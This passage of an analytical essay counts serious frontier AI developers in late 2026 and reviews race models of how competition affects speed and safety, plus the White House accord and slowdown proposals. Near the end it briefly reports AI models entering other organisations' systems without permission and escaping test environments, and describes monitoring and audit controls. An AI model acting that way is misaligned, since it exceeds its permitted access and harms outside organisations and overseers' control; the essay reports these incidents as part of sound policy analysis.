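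Goldstein and Salib describe how this competition might continue once AI is far more powerful. In their scenario for 2045, four AI companies have automated about 6% of a world economy that is six times as large as today's. Each has $10 trillion in annual revenue but keeps only 1% as profit, because its rivals and followers prevent it from charging more. They offer this as one possibility among many. The scenario requires followers to stay close from now until 2045, including the period when AI takes over AI research.

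### Perhaps not close enough for AGI

A lag that stays the same in months can mean a growing difference in ability. One common measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For programming, scaling01 says this length has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a follower five months behind can handle tasks about 42% as long as the leader's. If AI research assistants shortened the doubling time to one month, a follower with the same lag could handle tasks 3% as long.

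The leader could use its better model to pull further ahead in research. It could also stop selling access, which would keep followers from distilling the model and leave them fewer results to imitate. In that case, a lead of a few months just before AGI could determine which company reaches it first, and perhaps whether any other company reaches it soon enough to matter.

A short lead may not be so decisive. Experiments need chips and time even when AI designs them, so research may not speed up as much as coding does. Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. AGI may also arrive gradually, with no obvious end point, in which case a company five months behind would still get most of the benefits.

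Some followers may not see themselves as in this race. Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A developer with that aim can succeed without being first.

Whether followers can stay close depends largely on whether the leaders keep selling their best models. A lab that kept them for its own research would give up revenue, and Anthropic, with its enormous purchase commitments, could hardly do that for long. Google and Meta could keep a model private for longer because they have revenue from other businesses, so followers may find it harder to stay close if a large corporation takes the lead.

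## How many serious competitors there are in late 2026

Counts of serious AI developers in late 2026 range from two to ten. The counts differ because people measure different things, such as test scores, chips or revenue, and disagree about how far behind the leader a serious developer can be.

### Test scores

In late November, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, followed by OpenAI with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. The other companies were far behind. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 46 and Meta's Muse Wonder 44, and no SpaceX model had more than 50. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) gives DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 32 points each.

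There are three serious competitors if a developer has to be within five points of the leader to count, and still three if the limit is 14 points. Raising the limit to 21 adds Moonshot, Meta and perhaps SpaceX. DeepSeek and Z.ai qualify only if the limit is raised to 33.

More developers were within the same ten points of the leader in the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists six in mid-July: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceX, Z.ai and Meta. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had scored that high at the start of June. By November, three developers were within ten points, including Google, which had not been among the six. Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked Google seventh, behind Z.ai, on 4 September, but less than four weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Argon and returned to the top three in its ranking.

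The count also depends on which tests go into the index. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt it in October, one of the tests it removed was GDPval-AA, which measures office work in 44 occupations. Meta and Moonshot do extremely well on that test. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1,866, Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856. The ratings work as in chess, so when two models are D points apart, the stronger one's work should win a blind comparison with probability

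1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Opus 5.5 should therefore beat Muse Wonder Full only 51% of the time. It should beat Gemini 4 Carbon, in 14th place with 1,733, about 68% of the time. No OpenAI model is in the top 15. Someone who needs reports and spreadsheets could reasonably count Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot as the leaders and leave out Google and OpenAI.

The ranking is different for coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a program's maintainers would accept the model's changes, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% in October and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. The broad index is a better guide to progress towards AGI than either test, because AGI has to do most kinds of intellectual work and a developer's models can be very good at one kind and poor at others.

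Scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use for each answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57 points for that model at its highest effort setting and 43 at its lowest, which is one point below Muse Wonder. The index compares models at their most expensive settings, which suits a count of companies that could reach AGI but exaggerates the differences most customers would notice.

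### Months behind

The leaders have recently gained about four points a month on the index. At that rate, OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic in late November, and Google was a little over a month behind. SpaceX was about four months or more behind, and Moonshot and Meta were about five. DeepSeek and Z.ai were about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own researchers put their lag at three to six months. Counting only developers within three months of the lead gives three serious competitors, and extending the limit to six months gives six or seven.

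A much finer limit would be meaningless, because the tests can't measure such small differences. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 model between 140.9 and 143.7 on its index. The best models gain 14 points a year on that index, so the range equals 2.4 months of progress.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall, but by six or seven months in cybersecurity. If a serious competitor must be within six months of the leader, a developer could qualify overall but not in cybersecurity, the field that worries governments most.

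### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five developers' compute in December 2025 ranged from 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI to 0.62 million for SpaceX. By these estimates, the three other developers each had at least half as much as OpenAI, and SpaceX had just over a third. The estimates are very uncertain for Google and Meta, which don't disclose what share of their chips they use for AI research. If Google's true figure is at the top of Epoch AI's range, Google had the most compute, and only OpenAI clearly had more than half as much.

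Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers these five because Epoch AI believes they had more compute than any other AI developer in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI has not yet estimated the compute of Chinese developers, partly because it knows the American industry better.

The order has probably changed since December 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If their capacity grows as fast as their spending, Anthropic will end 2026 with about nine tenths as much compute as OpenAI, up from about two thirds. SpaceX has agreed to rent several hundred thousand chips to Anthropic and Google, so it may have only part of its data centres' capacity left for its own models.

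Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, even though both are among the largest owners of AI chips. If Microsoft stopped renting out a large part of its capacity, it could join the list fairly quickly.

### Revenue

A plain count treats a company with 1% of the market the same as one with 50%. Economists avoid this by calculating the effective number of competitors, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

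1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

If four companies each have 25% of the market, the squares of their shares add up to 0.25, and 1/0.25 is four. If they have 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the squares are 0.2025, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.325. 1/0.325 is about 3.1, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three companies of equal size.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's was more than $40 billion in August. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as those two combined, or roughly $11 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has 57% of the eight companies' revenue, OpenAI 34% and the six Chinese companies 9%. If the Chinese companies have equal revenue, the effective number of competitors is about 2.3.

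This effective number is too low for the whole market because it leaves out Google and the other corporations, which do not publish comparable figures for their models. If Google earned $20 billion a year from Gemini, the number would be 2.9, and at $40 billion it would be 3.2.

An estimate of total AI revenue lets us set limits on the effective number of competitors without guessing at Google's share. *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 survey of the labs for investors, cites an Exponential View estimate that AI revenue was running at $175 billion a year, and puts Anthropic at more than $60 billion. With OpenAI at $40 billion, about $75 billion is left for everyone else. The effective number would be 2.8 if a single company earned all of that, and 5.9 if thousands of tiny companies shared it. It is probably closer to 2.8, because some of the $75 billion may come from businesses that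 sell other companies' models.

Compute is spread more evenly than revenue. The same formula applied to Epoch AI's estimates gives 4.5 for the five developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX have large amounts of compute for AI but do not depend on selling their models. Revenue shares therefore understate the corporations' progress.

Counting everyone who uses Meta's assistant, by contrast, would overstate the company's strength as an AI developer, because many people come across the assistant in apps they opened for something else.

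### Whom governments treat as frontier developers

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a short AI safety agreement at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly supplies the others with chips, and the other five are the same developers that Epoch AI chose for their compute. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any foreign company. The list is weak evidence of ability because White House invitations depend partly on politics, but it does show which companies the US government thought it needed to include.

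California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its strictest rules apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold of this kind can miss a developer that trains efficiently or is good at copying others. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly a twentieth of 10²⁶ calculations, yet the model scored about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

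California's law can also cover a company that has not yet released a leading model. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips for 38 days. To reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, each chip would have had to perform 1.9 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. The chips could have done this if Microsoft used low-precision arithmetic, so the law may well cover Microsoft.

### What commentators count

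The lowest count is two. In July, Kan and colleagues described "a two horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Lambert also put only these two in his first tier, with Google and xAI in the second, and was unsure where Meta belonged. Both counts exclude Google, which has since become harder to justify. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon soon after Lambert wrote and was five points from the lead in November.

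Goldstein and Salib count "three, maybe three and a half" companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI. They treat Meta as a follower. Their 2026 essay cites a 2024 paper by Korinek and Vipra for its list of frontier companies, and that paper came out before Meta rebuilt its laboratory. FutureSearch reached a similar conclusion when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model. It considered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI effectively tied, called xAI's models underwhelming and said Meta had not yet recovered from Llama 4.

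*The Warring States Period* gives the highest count, ten "at-scale labs": five "very credible" American developers (the same five that signed the White House agreement), four Chinese labs, and France's Mistral. The investor who wrote it had expected high costs to leave only OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of established companies, but he changed his mind when he saw how willing investors were to finance challengers. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion and Z.ai $4 billion. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could use money from their other businesses to pay for repeated attempts.

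But a company that can afford repeated attempts may still fail every time. The survey describes SpaceX's Grok 4.5 as "not a true frontier model" and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as behind the leaders. Its ten labs are better described as companies still trying to build frontier models, and two of them are hard to call competitors for AGI. Mistral was about 20 points behind the leader in October, and MiniMax, one of the four Chinese labs, is not among the strongest Chinese developers on recent tests.

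None of these counts includes the new startups founded by famous researchers. FutureSearch forecasts that Reflection, one of the few to have released a model, has an even chance of reaching the frontier by October 2031. It gives Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's lab, an even chance by 2036. I wouldn't put much trust in such precise dates, but the startups would have to improve extremely fast to affect the count soon.

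### The developers against the four tests

The table shows how eleven developers do on the four tests of a serious competitor. The lags are rough estimates for late November 2026, mostly from the Artificial Analysis index.

| Developer | Trains its own models | Lag | Compute for the next generation | Independent of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | None | Yes, almost all rented | Yes, though rivals own shares and supply chips |
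| OpenAI | Yes | Under 1 month | Yes, almost all rented | Yes, though Microsoft owns 27% |
| Google | Yes | About 1 month | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | About 5 months | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, with some distillation | About 4 months or more | Yes, if it keeps enough for itself | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Unknown: no general model near the frontier | Yes | Yes, though it earns a lot from OpenAI |
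| Amazon | Yes | Months in coding, longer in science | Yes | Yes, though it owns shares in both leading labs |
| Moonshot | Yes, reportedly with distillation | About 5 months | Doubtful under US chip rules | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Yes, reportedly with distillation | 3 to 8 months | Doubtful | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes, reportedly with distillation | Unclear, but strong in office work | Doubtful | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes, reportedly with distillation | About 8 months | Doubtful | Yes |

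Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pass all four tests even with a three-month limit. With a six-month limit, Meta also passes and SpaceX probably does, which makes five. Three is the better count of companies that could reach AGI first from their current positions. To include those that might take the lead within a year or so, five is better, since Google rose from seventh to third in less than a month and Meta went from a failed model to near the frontier in eighteen months.

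Loosening the compute test would add Moonshot and perhaps DeepSeek, raising the total to six or seven. That would be reasonable if they get around the chip rules or can keep making up for scarce chips with better methods. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would bring the total to eight or nine, but only if having the means to build a frontier model counts as much as having built one.

If the independence test also excluded developers that depend on a rival for a large part of their computers, Google would be the only serious competitor within three months of the frontier. Anthropic would fail because it rents from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and OpenAI would fail because it rents from Microsoft and Amazon. Before SpaceX absorbed it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The stricter test is of little use for counting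 rivals, because it excludes the developers of the two best models, but it shows how much the present total depends on corporations continuing to rent computers to labs that compete with them.

### How the number has changed since late 2024

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also the three strongest developers at the end of 2024 by most accounts, and xAI was close to them. In the user votes that Korinek and Vipra reported that November, OpenAI was first, xAI third and Anthropic fourth, with only small differences between them. Meta had the best American open-weight models and was probably about six months behind. Counting developers up to six months behind therefore gives five in late 2024, the same five as in late 2026.

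By another measure, OpenAI led alone. It released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Its o1 model reached 142.7 points on Epoch AI's index in December, and no other developer beat that until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025. Artificial Analysis likewise found that only one or two labs at a time were at the frontier for most of the period since late 2022. If those measures are right, the top of the field is somewhat more crowded now than it was then because Anthropic and Google caught up, with little contribution from the corporations that entered later.

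Corporate money has clearly kept xAI and Meta in the field. xAI became part of SpaceX, which can pay for chips that xAI would otherwise have had to fund with investors' money. Meta paid for a second attempt after Llama 4 failed, a failure that might have bankrupted a company with no other source of income. Without corporate money, the count at six months could easily have fallen to three, although xAI had been good at raising its own funds.

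Microsoft and Amazon have moved closer to being serious competitors but don't yet count among them. Neither had a leading model of its own in late 2024. Microsoft now has a strong base model, and Amazon has a good, cheap coding model. Moonshot, a startup with far less compute than either, has risen further since then than any other developer.

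## What the number of competitors does to speed, safety and agreements

A developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to work faster and test less. Since 2013, economists and philosophers have modeled how strong this reason is and how it changes when another competitor joins. In most of the models, more competitors mean a higher risk of disaster. But the models mostly leave out the dangers of having too few developers, and their results differ on whether rivals can restrain each other.

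### Why a race makes developers cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care which team succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

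Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

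s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n).

If μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous, but it gains just as much by improving its chances.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows its own skill but not its rivals'. Strong teams then expect to win without taking risks, and in a larger field the winner is more likely to be strong. A high μ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. With e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5% if μ is 6, but raises it from 56% to 72% if μ is 1.

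AI development in 2026 looks closer to the dangerous case. The three leading developers are about a month apart, so a precaution that takes several weeks can change who is ahead. However, the model assumes a single choice of precautions and a single winner, while real developers release a new AI system every few months and can change their precautions each time.

### Whether an entrant divides resources or adds to them

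*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes each firm as splitting its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

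They also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of bringing the winner a gain of 50 and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Even for the winner, the expected value is 30 − 40 = −10. But if one of four firms drops out and the others continue, it still faces an expected loss of 40 from a catastrophe. If it stays, it also has a one-in-four chance of the expected gain of 30, which reduces its expected loss to 32.5. All four would be better off if they all stopped, but no firm gains by stopping alone.

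This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* points out. A rule that binds every firm would protect each of them from the others. The warnings may also be partly publicity, and the model gives no way to tell these motives apart.

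The critical number also determines whether corporate money makes AGI safer or more dangerous. Extra resources for each firm always make AGI arrive sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can put more into both speed and safety, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fit the safer case better than Meta's new laboratory does, since they gave an existing developer more resources without creating another one. However, nobody has measured the critical number for AI, so it is unclear whether the industry is above or below it.

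It is also debatable whether the total is fixed. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic can't rent a chip that SpaceX is using for Grok, so in the short run a new competitor partly divides the existing supply. But over several years, corporations order more chips and build more data centres, so their entry adds to the total.

### How rivalry changes the pace

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives every lab its own compute, so a new lab adds to the total instead of splitting a fixed amount. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

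Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over the period. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When labs move more slowly, they learn more about safety before they build each stronger model, but they also spend more months exposed to the models they already have. In Gan's main calculation, the added learning has the larger effect, so delay reduces the total hazard, and it helps most when labs are moving fast.

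The condition that determines how fast labs go has five symbols:

- V is the value of a month: how much the total hazard falls if all the labs take one month longer.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a lab values the same profit if it comes a month later.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning commercial leadership. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ.
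- π is the value of that leadership as a share of everything the labs stand to own at the end.

Suppose one of the N labs considers finishing a month earlier. It produces 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its decision adds only V/N to the danger. In return it gains r from earlier profits and κ(N−1)π/N from better odds of winning. It keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N.

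Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

If the labs chose one pace together, they would take the whole hazard into account and ignore the prize, because one of them wins it at any speed. They would therefore slow down until V = r.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and, for three labs, π at 0.5. With this κ, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third of the time. The right-hand side comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Three racing labs therefore refuse any delay that reduces hazard by less than 8.3% a month, while a joint decision would accept one that reduces it by 0.25%.

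| Labs | Required benefit from a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, one common pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

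The results for four and five labs are the same because safety takes 5% of compute, so a lab cannot spend more than 95% on research.

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research, then used the model to calculate how the outcome changes with two labs, four labs or a common pace. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common pace still lowers the risk, to 3.8%. Below about 12%, Gan can't make the model produce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, though they didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

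The effect of another lab also depends on how the hazard is divided among labs. In the table, each lab carries 1/N of the hazard, so adding a lab creates danger only by making the others hurry. Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The required benefit then peaks at 8.3% with three labs and falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each lab may do less capability research as the field grows, but with up to five labs the total risk still rises because there are more places where something can go wrong.

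A developer can add to this pressure without being level with the leaders. Under Gan's formula for the prize, a fourth lab five months behind three equal ones would have about a 19% chance of winning, compared with 25% if it were level. Meta and Moonshot were roughly that far behind in late November. But if a few months' lead lets a lab automate its research first, κ would be much higher and a follower would matter less.

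### Why publishing everything would end the race

In Gan's model the race disappears if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about building stronger AI. All the labs then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead, and the term κ(N−1)π drops out.

Publication also makes each lab act as if it counted the full hazard of its own research. A lab that keeps its findings private gets the whole benefit of finishing a month earlier but counts only 1/N of the added hazard. If it publishes, its findings help every lab a little, and its own work brings its finish forward by only 1/N as much. The benefit then shrinks to match the share of the hazard it counts, so Nr becomes r and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

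Existing open-weight releases fall well short of this. Developers usually release older or weaker models and keep their best training methods private. Publication also helps developers in other countries, which Gan's model leaves out, and helps anyone who wants to misuse the technology.

### Whether a rich corporation has more to lose

Gan's condition suggests one reason large corporations might be more careful than startups. π equals Π/(Π + N × B), where Π is the value of winning and B is what each company keeps if it survives but loses. A corporation with a valuable business in advertising or retail has a large B. If each of three competitors had three times the B that Gan assumes, π would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

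This applies only to businesses that would survive a rival's victory. If OpenAI or Anthropic built an AGI that replaced office software or web search, Microsoft or Google could lose much of its existing income, and protecting that income would be another reason to win. Amazon's warehouses and delivery network are less exposed to this risk, and a company with a stake in the winning lab would also lose less.

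### Whether rivals can hold each other back

Two developers can sometimes slow down without any agreement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

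A firm's profit grows with its own ability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both move only as fast as safety, their profits grow at g(α − β). Holding back is therefore worth more to both when the yearly risk from racing is higher than the growth they give up:

risk > (1 − g)(α − β).

If racing would increase profits by 20% a year and safety advances half as fast as the firms can, the yearly risk of disaster has to exceed 10% before the firms would choose not to race. This threshold is high because of the assumption that firms count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

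Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when risk is low. When risk is high, racing is no longer stable and both firms can hold back. A leader then stops at a chosen distance beyond safety and waits, while a follower catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops holding back can build a large lead before its rival notices. Noticing can take months, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

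Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, with μ and e both at 1, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% when every team knows how skilled the others are, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. Their teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use this knowledge only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so they can also use what they know to reward restraint. That assumption fits AI companies better, but only as long as a rival's lead develops slowly enough for the others to respond.

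Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. More competitors would probably make restraint harder, since each firm has more rivals to watch and any one that keeps racing can undermine the others' restraint. The forecasts also differ on what happens when one firm moves first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a convincing promise. In Gan's three-lab case, when one lab cuts its research to the common pace, the others respond by cutting theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring.

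### What people did in an experimental race

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

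Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in the two groups chose unsafe development about equally often. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it did not.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of what a player did next. In the most complete analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 80% higher if the opponent had done so in the previous round. Falling behind had a weaker effect. After a round in which both had played safe, each step behind raised the odds by about a third. That result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first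 choice. It also didn't hold for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The study's title therefore puts more weight on falling behind than the data justify, and it would be more accurate if it described players copying an opponent's unsafe choice.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the number of competitors, because every race had two. A reckless player also risked only their own winnings, but an AI catastrophe would hurt careful developers too, which gives each company less reason to avoid it than the players had. However, companies have safety staff, boards and lawyers, and more time to think than someone playing a game.

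Evidence from the companies is harder to interpret. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the closure of safety teams at major labs as a sign that the race has led them to minimize safety spending. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Rivalry may have contributed to both, but companies without close rivals also ignore warnings. On the day of that report, OpenAI also said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", even though such a delay is costly for a company in a race.

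### What is lost with fewer developers

Gan's formula implies that merging the competing labs into one would cut the risk from 75% to 6%, because a single lab would behave like labs that had agreed on a common pace. But the formula includes only the labs' own profits and their loss in a catastrophe. It leaves out what customers gain from competition and what a single developer could do with its power.

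A company that alone controlled AGI could decide who may use it and at what price. If AGI did most intellectual work, governments and other businesses would depend on that company and have no other supplier. Powerful people have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as officials, engineers and soldiers, who can refuse. AGI could make much of that cooperation unnecessary, so a small group inside the company, or in a government that controlled it, could gain political power that nobody could take back. If there are several developers, each can resist the others to some extent, and employees who object to their company's actions can leave for a rival.

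Competition can also reward safety. Businesses give AI agents access to their files, accounts and customers, so they have good reason to avoid a model that behaves unpredictably. But they can leave a careless developer only if another one offers a comparable model. This pressure works well against failures that hurt the customer but badly against dangers to other people, such as a model that helps someone develop a biological weapon, because the customer who chose the cheaper model doesn't pay for the damage.

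Rivalry doesn't always speed up releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may wait for a rival to try something first and learn from its mistakes. They also find that companies are more likely to race to release too early as their technology becomes more alike. AI developers hire from one another and sometimes train models on each other's outputs, so additional companies may add less variety than expected.

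The second and third developers probably do the most to prevent one company from dominating, and the sixth adds much less. But they also add the most risk in Gan's calculations, where the second lab adds 47 percentage points, the third 22 and the fourth 6. So no number of developers is safe on both counts. A shared rule for several independent developers looks better than a merger because it could slow the race without giving one company control of the technology.

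Such rules also carry risks. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Google or Meta could easily pay $100 million to meet a requirement, but the same expense could ruin a startup.

A merger or rule limited to one country would also not end the international race. Even if the United States had only one developer, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies would be some months behind it. They would put less pressure on it than American rivals do now, but they would overtake it if it took several extra years.

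### The White House accord

Five of the American developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for all of it. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

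The accord came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

Meta, one of the corporate entrants, did most to produce the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg developed the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

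The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it doesn't change the race in Gan's model. It could still make the race less dangerous if the audits led companies to do more safety work. Gan estimates that raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every lab's compute would lower the risk from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by moving more of their remaining compute from customers to capability research. The 54% estimate is generous to the accord, which doesn't specify how much companies must spend on safety.

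### Proposals to slow down

Agreements about speed have gone less far. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support the international effort a slowdown would need.

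Two months later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capability research. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses each principle in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

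*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". At the leaders' recent pace on the Artificial Analysis index, six weeks of progress slightly exceeds Anthropic's late-November lead over either OpenAI or Google. By Gan's formula, however, falling six weeks behind two equal rivals only lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%. But Gan chose κ to fit an assumed race, and Anthropic may know better how much a few weeks matter.

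The delay probably does little for the world as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and its rivals are continuing their work. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build it first.

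OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). This deals with a weakness of acting alone, since all the labs would stop at the same point. But they would have to agree on how to measure ability, and each would want a measure that left it room to grow.

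### Antitrust law

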